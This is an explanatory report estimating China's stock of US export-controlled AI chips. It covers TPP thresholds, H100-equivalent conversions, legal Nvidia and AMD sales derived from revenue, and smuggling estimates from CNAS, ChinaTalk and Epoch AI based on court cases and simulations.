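# China's stockpile of export-controlled AI chips: estimates of its size and yearly growth

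## What counts as a controlled chip and how a stock of them is measured

China's stockpile of export-controlled AI chips consists of the foreign processors in mainland China that now require a US government licence to ship there. At the end of 2025 it came to roughly 2.4 million chips, with about the combined computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100s. Researchers use the H100 as a standard unit for comparing computing power. Smugglers brought in fewer than half a million of the chips. Chinese companies bought nearly all the others legally, before the United States restricted those models.

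Nobody has counted these chips, so the total is the sum of separate estimates for legal purchases and smuggling. Researchers can work out legal sales fairly closely because the companies that sell chips to China publish accounts. Smuggling estimates are much less certain because researchers have to infer them from court cases, black-market reporting and trade records. The total in H100s therefore depends a good deal on which smuggling estimate it includes. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts legal purchases at just over 460,000 H100s' worth of computing power and smuggled chips at about 452,000, for a total of about 0.91 million. With the same legal figure, a total of 1.1 million would require smuggled chips worth about 640,000 H100s.

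### AI accelerators and the rules that control them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. The arithmetic involved is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary computer processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator does many thousands in parallel. Most leading accelerators also have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. *AI chips*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, includes a database of more than 180 accelerators. Only a handful of them matter for China's controlled stock, and Nvidia designed almost all of those.

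How fast an accelerator runs depends on how precisely it stores its numbers. An 8-bit number takes up half the space of a 16-bit one, and most recent chips get through 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. US export rules allow for this by multiplying speed by number length. The result is a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

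Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by bit length, is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. TPP is the same at 16 bits because the speed halves as the bit length doubles. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia later designed for Chinese customers, has a TPP of 296 × 8, or 2,368. Both speeds are "dense" figures, meaning they exclude a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the numbers in Nvidia's brochures.

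The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if its speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations (a measure named TPP a year later) was 4,800 or more and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600, so the rule covered both it and the much faster H100.

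A chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, so Nvidia could avoid the controls by slowing the link without reducing arithmetic performance. It did this with the A800 and the H800, which ChinaTalk notes had roughly the arithmetic performance of the A100 and the H100. A slower link matters when thousands of chips work together on one model, but it is a modest handicap compared with a cut in arithmetic performance. BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition on link speed, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself. By then the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

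The 2023 rule also added a second parameter, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Otherwise, a company could have sold several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. The rule created a lower tier of control, which started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of at least moderate density. Nvidia plainly designed the H20 around the rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is just under the 3.2 at which a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 would have been controlled.

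The H20 came under control in April 2025 without BIS publishing a new threshold. Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it that H20 exports violated an older restriction, which bans the export of even weaker chips to China if the buyer will put them in a supercomputer. IFP had made this argument shortly before. It calculated that a data centre could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer. Three Chinese companies had about 1.3 million on order, so they would have needed some 500 separate data centres to comply.

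A chip can become controlled without any change to the chip or its TPP. Exporting a controlled chip requires a licence, which the government can grant or refuse, so a controlled chip is not necessarily banned. Since January 2026, the United States has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case.

### Three meanings of "China's chips"

Published figures for China's chips differ partly because they describe different things.

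The controlled stock, the widest count of foreign hardware, includes every foreign AI chip in mainland China that would need a licence to be exported there today. It totals roughly 2.4 million chips. Most of them entered China legally, such as A100s that Chinese companies bought in 2021 and H20s from 2024.

A much smaller group consists of models that were never legal to sell in China, such as Nvidia's H100 and newer B200. The H200 also belonged to this group until the end of 2025. Any of these chips in China at that date had been smuggled in, and articles about export enforcement are usually about this group. Older models have to be classified by date of sale as well as by name, because a Chinese buyer could lawfully get an A100 in September 2022 but a few months later could get one only with a licence or by smuggling.

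Another measure is all the AI computing power that Chinese companies can use, which ChinaTalk puts at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. About 904,000 of that comes from Chinese-made chips, chiefly Huawei's, and about 1,026,000 from chips outside China that Chinese companies use remotely. Foreign chips inside the country, legal and smuggled together, make up only about a third of the total, so treating the 2.8 million as a count of controlled chips in China would overstate them about threefold.

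Epoch AI's "China" category combines Huawei's chips with the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Smuggled chips are in a separate category, which the chart hides by default. Neither category includes rented computing.

### H100-equivalents

A B200 performs far more operations per second than an H20, so a simple count of chips is a poor measure of a stockpile's computing power. Researchers usually convert each model into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure instead. ChinaTalk uses the same method.

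The A100 converts to 624 / 1,979, or 0.32 of an H100. The H200 counts as exactly 1 because its processor speed is the same as the H100's, although it has more and faster memory. Nvidia rates the B200 at 4,500 to 5,000 trillion operations per second, depending on the system around it, and the usual conversion of 2.5 matches the top of that range.

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100e | Controlled since |
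|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | October 2022 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | October 2023 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.0 | its release |
| B200 | up to 5,000 | up to 40,000 | 2.5 | its release |

Some newer estimates use Nvidia's B300 as the unit instead. One B300-equivalent is worth roughly 2.5 H100e.

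For all the chips in the table, H100e is TPP divided by 15,832, so published conversions can be checked against TPP. From October 2023, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Since 4,800 / 15,832 is 0.30, no chip that could be exported to China without a licence after that date can be worth more than 0.30 H100e. ChinaTalk converts AMD's MI308X, a rival to the H20, at about 0.66, which is more than twice that limit and looks too high. The count includes only 32,500 of these chips, so the error has little effect on the total.

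Measuring the stock in H100e rather than in number of chips can reverse which part of the supply is larger. Among legal sales, A100s outnumber H800s by about 198,000 to 116,000, but the H800s provide more computing power, at 116,000 H100e to 62,000. Legal purchases also make up about four-fifths of the controlled stock by number. However, three-quarters of those purchases were H20s, at 0.15 H100e each, while smugglers favour the most powerful models because a weak chip is as hard to hide as a strong one. One B200 matches about 17 H20s, so about 90,000 B200s would equal all the H20s China bought. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and legal chips provide about the same computing power. If the total is 1.1 million H100e, the smuggled part is larger.

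### Where the measure misleads

Even well-tuned workloads typically use only 35 to 50 per cent of a chip's peak arithmetic performance, and poorly tuned ones can fall to 10 or 20 per cent. Counting in H100e also gives a smuggled chip the same value as one that came with Nvidia's support, although ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips and that nobody knows how well other engineers can repair one.

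The largest distortion concerns the H20, and it comes from the difference between training a model and running it (inference). A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's numerical weights from memory, but it does little arithmetic with each weight, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the chip can generate tokens, and Nvidia did not reduce memory speed in the H20. The H20's memory delivers about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

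That is an advantage of nearly 20 per cent, and IFP rates the H20 as 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. On that basis, each H20 counts as 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15, an eightfold difference. China's 1.5 million H20s would equal 1.8 million H100s for inference, compared with about 224,000 H100e in the standard count. The gap between the two counts is wider than ChinaTalk's range of uncertainty about smuggling. IFP therefore proposed memory bandwidth as a third control parameter, alongside TPP and performance density.

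The 1.2 figure for the H20 also has limits. When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. The same happens when a model takes in a long prompt. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, in a test the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November 2026, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second with 1,536 requests running at once, or 32 for each user. With five requests it produced about 800, or 161 for each user. A conversion factor for inference has to assume some point between such extremes, and the H20's value depends on that assumption. It seems safe to say that 0.15 is too low for inference, though a flat 1.2 is probably too high for a busy data centre.

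In the same month, Epoch AI published an alternative measure, the *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), which compares AI hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. Its scores are in equivalents of the GB300, a recent Nvidia product, as Nexithon Technologies notes. Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, then applied the index to chip sales. The capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

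The index probably rates the H20 higher relative to the H100 than H100e does, as any measure that gives weight to memory should. But it could also make China's stock as a whole look smaller relative to the rest of the world's. If inference capacity is growing so much faster than arithmetic, the newest hardware must be gaining more on the index than it does in H100e, and most of China's legally bought chips are old or deliberately weakened designs. H100e remains the common unit for comparing estimates of China's stock. It is reasonable for training but a poor guide to how many users those chips can serve.

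### How the stock changes from year to year

One identity links the size of the stock to its growth:

stock next year = stock now + legal imports + smuggled chips − retirements

The two middle terms together make up the annual addition. Every term must use the same unit, either chips or H100e, and cover only chips physically in mainland China. The equation therefore excludes an H100 in Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rents it.

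Published data do not fit the identity exactly. Epoch AI counts chips by owner and does not track where they are, although it thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. It counts a chip when the seller records the revenue, on delivery to the immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chip runs in a data centre. A chip delivered in December 2025 may therefore count towards the 2025 stock but not be used until spring 2026.

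Legal and smuggled chips also need to be counted separately to avoid counting any twice. Most smuggling begins with a lawful sale to a buyer in a permitted country, so the seller records the chip as a sale to that country. If the figure for legal imports covers only sales to Chinese customers, the chip appears once in China's stock, as a smuggled chip. It would appear twice in a worldwide total unless it was subtracted from the first country's share.

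Estimators leave out retirements more often than any other term. ChinaTalk acknowledges that its total does not subtract chips that have burned out. Such a total counts every chip that ever arrived, so it is an upper limit on how many of those chips remain in the stock. The oldest A100s in China were about five years old at the end of 2025, so the omission matters more each year.

ChinaTalk estimates the stock of smuggled chips using this identity. It starts with 140,000 H100e for 2024, a figure from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, and treats earlier smuggling as minor. It then adds 312,000 for 2025 and subtracts nothing, for a total of 452,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

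### Medians and 90% intervals

Figures like these come from simulation. The researcher gives each uncertain input, such as the number of chips in a typical smuggled shipment, a range of possible values with a probability for each. A computer then picks one value for every input at random, works out the total and repeats the process. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times for its estimate of smuggling in 2025. Half of the results fall above the median and half below. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. If the researcher's assumptions are sound, the true number has a 90% chance of lying inside it. Epoch AI reports its estimates in the same form, and warns that a missing interval means only that it has no probabilistic model for that number.

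ChinaTalk gives 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e as the 90% interval for all smuggled chips. The interval's ends are the sums of the lower ends for 2024 and 2025 (17,500 and 176,000) and of the upper ends (780,000 and 565,000). Adding the ends this way would be correct if the errors in the two years' estimates always went in the same direction. If the errors are even partly independent, both years will rarely hit their extremes together, and the true interval is narrower. The interval for China's total computing power, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, has the same flaw, because its ends closely match the sums of the corresponding ends for its four parts.

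Adding medians causes a similar problem when a distribution is lopsided. The upper end of the 2024 interval is 640,000 above the median, while the lower end is only 122,500 below it. The median of the two-year total is therefore probably somewhat higher than 452,000, the sum of the two medians.

Overlapping intervals can also make a ranking look less certain than it is. In Epoch AI's example, the intervals for two companies' holdings of Nvidia chips overlap. Part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, which moves both companies up or down together, so the company with the larger estimate may be ahead in nearly every round of the simulation.

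An uncertainty interval covers only the sources of uncertainty that the researcher included in the model. ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after it added one newly reported case, an alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

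## Foreign chips China bought legally through 2025

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had legally bought about 1.97 million foreign AI chips, with the combined computing power of about 463,000 H100s. Nvidia and AMD do not publish how many chips they sell in China, so researchers divide the companies' revenue by an estimated price per chip. ChinaTalk based its count on data from Epoch AI, which does this calculation for each chip model and each quarter.

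### From revenue to a number of chips

Every three months, Nvidia reports how much its data centre division earned. It splits the figure into compute, which is mostly AI chips and the servers that hold them, and networking, which is the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch AI starts with compute and assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 per cent of it. It then estimates each model's share, mainly from Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides that revenue by an average price from press reports and analysts:

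number of chips = compute revenue × the model's share ÷ average price

The H20 is the easiest model to track because Nvidia designed it for China and sold it freely there for only about 14 months. Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 13 per cent of that, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20. Nvidia (2025) reported another $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the next quarter, which brings the total to nearly $18 billion.

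Most press reports from 2024 put the price at $12,000 to $15,000 per chip. Epoch AI uses a central value of $12,200 for 2024, with a range of $10,000 to $15,000, and $11,400 for 2025, with a range of $10,000 to $13,000.

| Period | H20 revenue | Average price | H20s sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.09 million |
| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 0.40 million |
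| Total | $17.9 billion | about $12,000 | 1.49 million |

The result is almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure of 1,495,352. The last few digits aren't meaningful, because the price is known only to within a few thousand dollars.

Other estimates are similar. Analysts told Reuters that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also cites estimates of roughly a million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China that year. IFP valued the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in spring 2025 at $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. These figures may partly come from the same analysts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

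### The count by model

ChinaTalk counts six models, four from Nvidia and two from AMD.

| Chip | Maker | On sale in China without a licence | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| MI250X | AMD | 2021 to October 2022 | 3,000 | 582 |
| A800 | Nvidia | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | Nvidia | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
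| H20 | Nvidia | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| MI308X | AMD | December 2023 to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Total | | | 1,966,141 | 462,724 |

H20s make up three-quarters of the chips but about half of the computing power. H800s are 6 per cent of the chips but provide 25 per cent of the computing power.

Chinese customers paid far more per unit of arithmetic performance for the H20 than for the H800. An H800 cost around $30,000 and counts as one H100e. An H20 cost $12,000 and counts as 0.15 H100e, or about $80,000 per H100e. Part of the difference may be because buyers had few alternatives by 2024. The difference is also consistent with the H20's strength in running models, which H100e doesn't measure.

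Nvidia has never published separate sales for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI infers them from China's total purchases. China accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's data centre sales while the two models were legal, and Epoch AI assigns them about 20 per cent of compute revenue. It prices the A800 like the A100, at $10,000 to $15,000, and the H800 like the H100, at $25,000 to $35,000. The H800 price has some direct support, since Reuters reported that servers with eight H800s sold for about $280,000.

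The AMD figures are less certain, but they hardly affect the total. AMD's accounts don't separate its AI chips from its ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI must estimate the split before it can apply a price. Epoch AI is also unsure whether AMD ever shipped the MI308X in high volume. Leaving out the MI308X would lower the total by less than 5 per cent. Counting each MI308X as at most 0.30 H100e would give a total of about 451,000 H100e.

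### Where the count could be wrong

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for all legal purchases and attributes the width mainly to uncertainty about A100 sales. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so researchers have to estimate how many went to China. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers probably bought between 10% and 20% of A100s before the controls.

ChinaTalk's figure of 198,000 A100s looks high for 2022 alone. At $12,200 each, they would have cost $2.4 billion. Nvidia's total compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that began in February 2022, and 20 per cent of that would pay for only about 185,000 A100s over the full year, but the controls began in October. The figure therefore has to include many chips from 2020 and 2021. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed with Epoch AI's sales data, which starts in 2022.

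The different starting dates may also explain the gap between the two totals. Epoch AI's median for all Nvidia chips sold officially to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, while ChinaTalk's four Nvidia models add up to 441,000. The gap equals about 130,000 A100s, which is plausible for two earlier years of sales. However, 400,000 is a round figure, so some of the gap may have other causes.

The estimate depends at least as much on the price of the H20 as on China's share of A100s. The same revenue implies sales of 1.24 million H20s at Epoch AI's highest prices and 1.79 million at its lowest, or 186,000 to 268,000 H100e. If ChinaTalk's A100 figure assumes a share of 15 per cent, raising the share from 10 to 20 per cent increases the A100s' contribution from about 42,000 to 83,000 H100e, a range half as wide.

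Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers. Part of that revenue pays for other components, so dividing all of it by the price of a chip overstates the number of chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an eight-chip H100 server costs 38 per cent more than the chips alone. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers themselves, so the average effect should be much smaller. Epoch AI allows for it by widening its price ranges.

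The method can be tested on Nvidia's sales outside China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China in both cases. Epoch AI's model had produced estimates of 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is 15 per cent too low. That is good accuracy for a method based on press reports of prices. There is no such total for the chip models sold in China.

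Estimates for a single quarter are less certain. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives 26,235 A800s for the second quarter of 2023, with an interval of 20,136 to 34,327. Some errors cancel out over several quarters, but an error in the assumed price would skew every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, which also makes it harder to tell how many chips arrived in a given calendar year. Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter across the calendar quarters it overlaps. If H20 sales were even across the fiscal year ending in January 2025, about 90,000 of the 1.09 million were sold in calendar 2025. Chinese companies would then have bought roughly a million H20s in 2024 and half a million in 2025.

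Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so some may never have entered mainland China. For example, a Chinese company could have installed A100s in a data centre in Singapore. This is less likely for the H20. Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the chip had no market outside China, although Epoch AI notes that one customer outside the country later bought about $500 million worth. If the count includes that sale, it is about 44,000 H20s, or 3 per cent, too high.

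### What Nvidia's accounts show about China

Nvidia's reported revenue from China is only a rough check on these estimates, because it covers all of Nvidia's products, and those products don't necessarily go to China.

Until late 2025, Nvidia sorted its revenue by the customer's billing address. In the quarter to July 2025, it billed $10.1 billion to Singapore and $2.8 billion to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the products billed to Singapore almost always went elsewhere. The $2.8 billion cannot include legal H20 exports to China, because these required a licence throughout the quarter and the US government granted the first licences in August.

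Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. The table compares the new figures, from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, with H20 sales to China.

| Fiscal year | Revenue from customers with headquarters in China | H20 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | none |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | about $13.3 billion |
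| February 2025 to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | about $4.7 billion |

The new figures are an even worse measure of H20 sales. Dividing the latest year's $19.7 billion by the price of an H20 would give 1.7 million chips, but the real number was about 410,000. The rest of the revenue came from products such as gaming chips and networking equipment, and from hardware that Chinese companies bought for use or resale elsewhere. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia still took $4.55 billion from customers headquartered in China, although it shipped no data centre chips there from the Hopper generation, which includes the H20.

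Despite the change of method, 13 per cent still seems a more accurate share to use for the H20 estimate than 19 per cent. Customers headquartered in China provided 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in the year to January 2025 and 22 per cent in the following quarter, but the H20 sales Nvidia reported for that quarter were only about 13 per cent of its compute revenue. Applying the 19 per cent share to compute revenue would raise the estimate of H20s sold in the year to January 2025 from 1.09 million to 1.6 million.

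The market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI cards to China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. That is more than four times the number of H20s implied by Nvidia's revenue. At $12,000 each, those cards would have cost $26 billion, which is more than Chinese-headquartered customers paid Nvidia for all products in the latest fiscal year. IDC must be including cheaper cards, or chips that reached China by other routes. IDC's figure for AMD is 160,000 cards, about five times ChinaTalk's figure for the MI308X. Even if all of them were MI308Xs, the extra chips would add at most 38,000 H100e, and the total would stay within ChinaTalk's interval.

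Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. That is consistent with the legal purchases here, since Epoch AI's estimates of 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips and about 710,000 H100e of Huawei chips add up to 5.6 per cent of a world total of roughly 20 million. The match isn't independent evidence for these estimates, because the share comes from the same sales model.

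### How the H20 trade stopped

Chinese demand for the H20 was rising quickly when the trade ended. Nvidia sold about 21,000 a week in the year to January 2025, and about 40,000 a week over the next ten weeks. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the chip to China. There was no grace period, so Nvidia couldn't deliver the chips it had already made for Chinese customers.

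Nvidia said that the licence requirement prevented $2.5 billion of H20 shipments in the quarter to April, and Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025) reported that the company expected to lose another $8 billion in the following quarter. At $11,400 per chip, the lost sales represent about 920,000 H20s. Without the requirement, China might have had about 2.4 million H20s by the end of July 2025 instead of 1.5 million. The lost sales and the $4.6 billion that Nvidia did sell add up to $15.1 billion. That is close to the $16 billion of orders that IFP described, so the two figures probably cover mostly the same orders.

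Nvidia also recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and supplies it had already agreed to buy. It had warned in April that the charge would be $5.5 billion. The charge confirms that a large part of the Chinese orders never left Nvidia's supply chain. But it can't be converted into a number of chips the way revenue can, because it reflects what Nvidia paid or owed for the goods rather than what customers would have paid, and some of it was for components not yet made into chips.

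President Trump reversed course in July 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Beijing then discouraged the purchases, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies were told to stop ordering Nvidia's chips after comments US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick made in an interview. The US government granted licences in August, but they produced only about $60 million in H20 revenue, according to Nvidia's annual report. That would buy about 5,000 chips, or roughly one day's sales at the pace of early 2025.

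Beijing's pressure may not be the only reason sales were low, because the licences covered only certain products and customers. Lack of interest in the chip is an unlikely explanation, since Chinese companies had placed orders worth billions of dollars a few months earlier. In August 2026, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data centre computing products in China in its sales forecast for the next quarter.

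## Smuggled chips estimated from court cases and black-market reporting

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about 466,000 controlled chips into China, with the combined computing power of about 663,000 H100s. Both numbers are medians from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public model of the trade. The 90% interval for computing power is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

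Two other public models give lower totals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) modeled 2024, and ChinaTalk extended that work to the end of 2025. All three models are based on criminal charges and journalists' interviews with people in the trade, and use Monte Carlo simulation to allow for unreported smuggling.

### Monte Carlo simulation on a small example

Suppose a researcher thinks that between 38 and 150 sellers sold smuggled chips in China in one year, and that the average seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two lowest values gives a total of about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million. That range is wider than it needs to be, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

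A simulation deals with this by drawing both values at random many times. Five draws might look like this:

| Draw | Sellers | Chips per seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 900 | 54,000 |
| 2 | 110 | 1,600 | 176,000 |
| 3 | 75 | 400 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 90 | 6,000 | 540,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

The median total is 100,000, but the large fourth draw raises the average to 180,000. Multiplying uncertain numbers usually produces this pattern, with most results clustered at the low end and a few very high ones.

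Many thousands of random draws based on these ranges give a median of about 118,000 chips and a 90% interval of about 19,000 to 750,000. The calculation assumes that both inputs follow a lognormal distribution, in which a value more than double the median is as likely as one less than half of it. It also treats the range for sellers as a 90% interval and the range for volume as a 95% interval.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

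*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS report, used the ranges in the example to estimate smuggling in 2024. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips.

One model of chip smuggling covers two scales. At the smaller scale, shell companies outside China buy chips from resellers and re-export them. At the larger scale, companies that present themselves as cloud providers buy in bulk and send part of the hardware to China.

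Grunewald and Fist based their estimate of the number of small sellers on a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, which found about 70 distributors openly advertising controlled chips. The newspaper's reporters made contact with 25 of them. Some of the others may have had nothing to sell, and some real sellers probably never advertise, so Grunewald and Fist allowed for roughly half or double that number.

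The volume per seller has a much larger effect on the result. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, and Grunewald and Fist used this as the bottom of their range. They set the top at 1,000 chips a month because journalists had also described single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. At 200 chips each, 75 sellers would have sold 15,000, about a ninth of the published median. Most of the estimate therefore depends on a judgement that the average seller handled far more chips than the news reports suggested.

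For the larger scale, Grunewald and Fist assumed that between one and ten cloud companies each ordered 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99 per cent of them. Three companies that each diverted two-thirds of 30,000 chips would supply 60,000. They put the chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024 at 75 per cent, the chance that the cloud companies did too at 20 per cent, and the chance that the whole framework was wrong at 5 per cent. Including the cloud companies in a fifth of the draws helps to raise the median from 118,000 in the simple example to about 140,000.

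As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist counted online listings for controlled chips on three Chinese sites and found 132, of which 57 were for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which would total about 98,000 chips across all the listings. But only some sellers gave a number, some listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same chips, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of how big it is.

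In October 2023, the same two researchers had estimated an even chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their median estimate rose elevenfold in less than two years, mainly because journalists had since found much larger deals. The researchers also warn that they focused on how smuggling could succeed, so they may have underestimated the difficulties.

### How one indictment changed ChinaTalk's estimate

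ChinaTalk took the CNAS median for 2024 and counted each chip as one H100, reasoning that smugglers prefer the best models. This slightly overstates the total, because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s, which are worth only 0.32 H100e each. Epoch AI accounts for this mix and converts the CNAS median to 103,000 H100e. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total through 2025 would be about 415,000 H100e instead of 452,000.

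For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, which accounted for the H20 ban, the arrival of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips and reported smuggling cases. After employees of the server maker Supermicro were indicted, ChinaTalk raised the lower limit on smuggling in its model, which increased its median estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Raising a lower limit moves the median because the simulation can no longer draw the smallest values. In a lognormal distribution, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the interval. ChinaTalk's final interval for 2025 is 176,000 to 565,000 H100e, which gives a median close to the published one:

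√(176,000 × 565,000) ≈ 315,000

If the upper end was also 565,000 before the indictment, the lower end must have been about 102,000, since √(102,000 × 565,000) is about 240,000. The indictment would then have raised the lower end by about 70 per cent.

Updating on such a large case was reasonable, but a model whose estimate changes this much after one case should probably have a wider interval. The top of ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is about three times the bottom, compared with nearly seven times in Epoch AI's model.

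### Epoch AI's count of diverted chips

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on diversion, when chips leave the legal supply chain, and the other on resale, when they reach a buyer in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should be about the same. If a Chinese company smuggles chips for itself through a shell company, the transfer from the shell company counts as the resale.

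Epoch AI collected the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or about 282,000 H100 equivalents.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Criminal charges against employees |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Gap between reported imports and an inventory |
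| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 | Court cases and press reports |

The smaller cases range from six chips to about 10,000. For one of them, the Hao Global case, Epoch AI takes its figure of 1,776 H100s from a plea deal. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged computing power, so the diversion estimate depends heavily on what happened in them.

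#### Supermicro

US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. ChinaTalk gives the amount as $2.6 billion. The authorities also arrested a company executive. The charges were unproven when Epoch AI published its model in April 2026.

Prosecutors specify deliveries to China for only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers, which they allege arrived in April and May 2025. That is about 16,000 chips at the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures. They also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered went to China through brokers, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

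Grunewald and Fist quote Supermicro's response to earlier reports of smuggling, in which the company said it follows all US export control requirements.

#### Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as a possible diversion and assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China. An inventory gap is weaker evidence of smuggling than an indictment, because the missing chips may be in a warehouse or at a site that nobody inspected.

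US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that it did not say any diversion had occurred.

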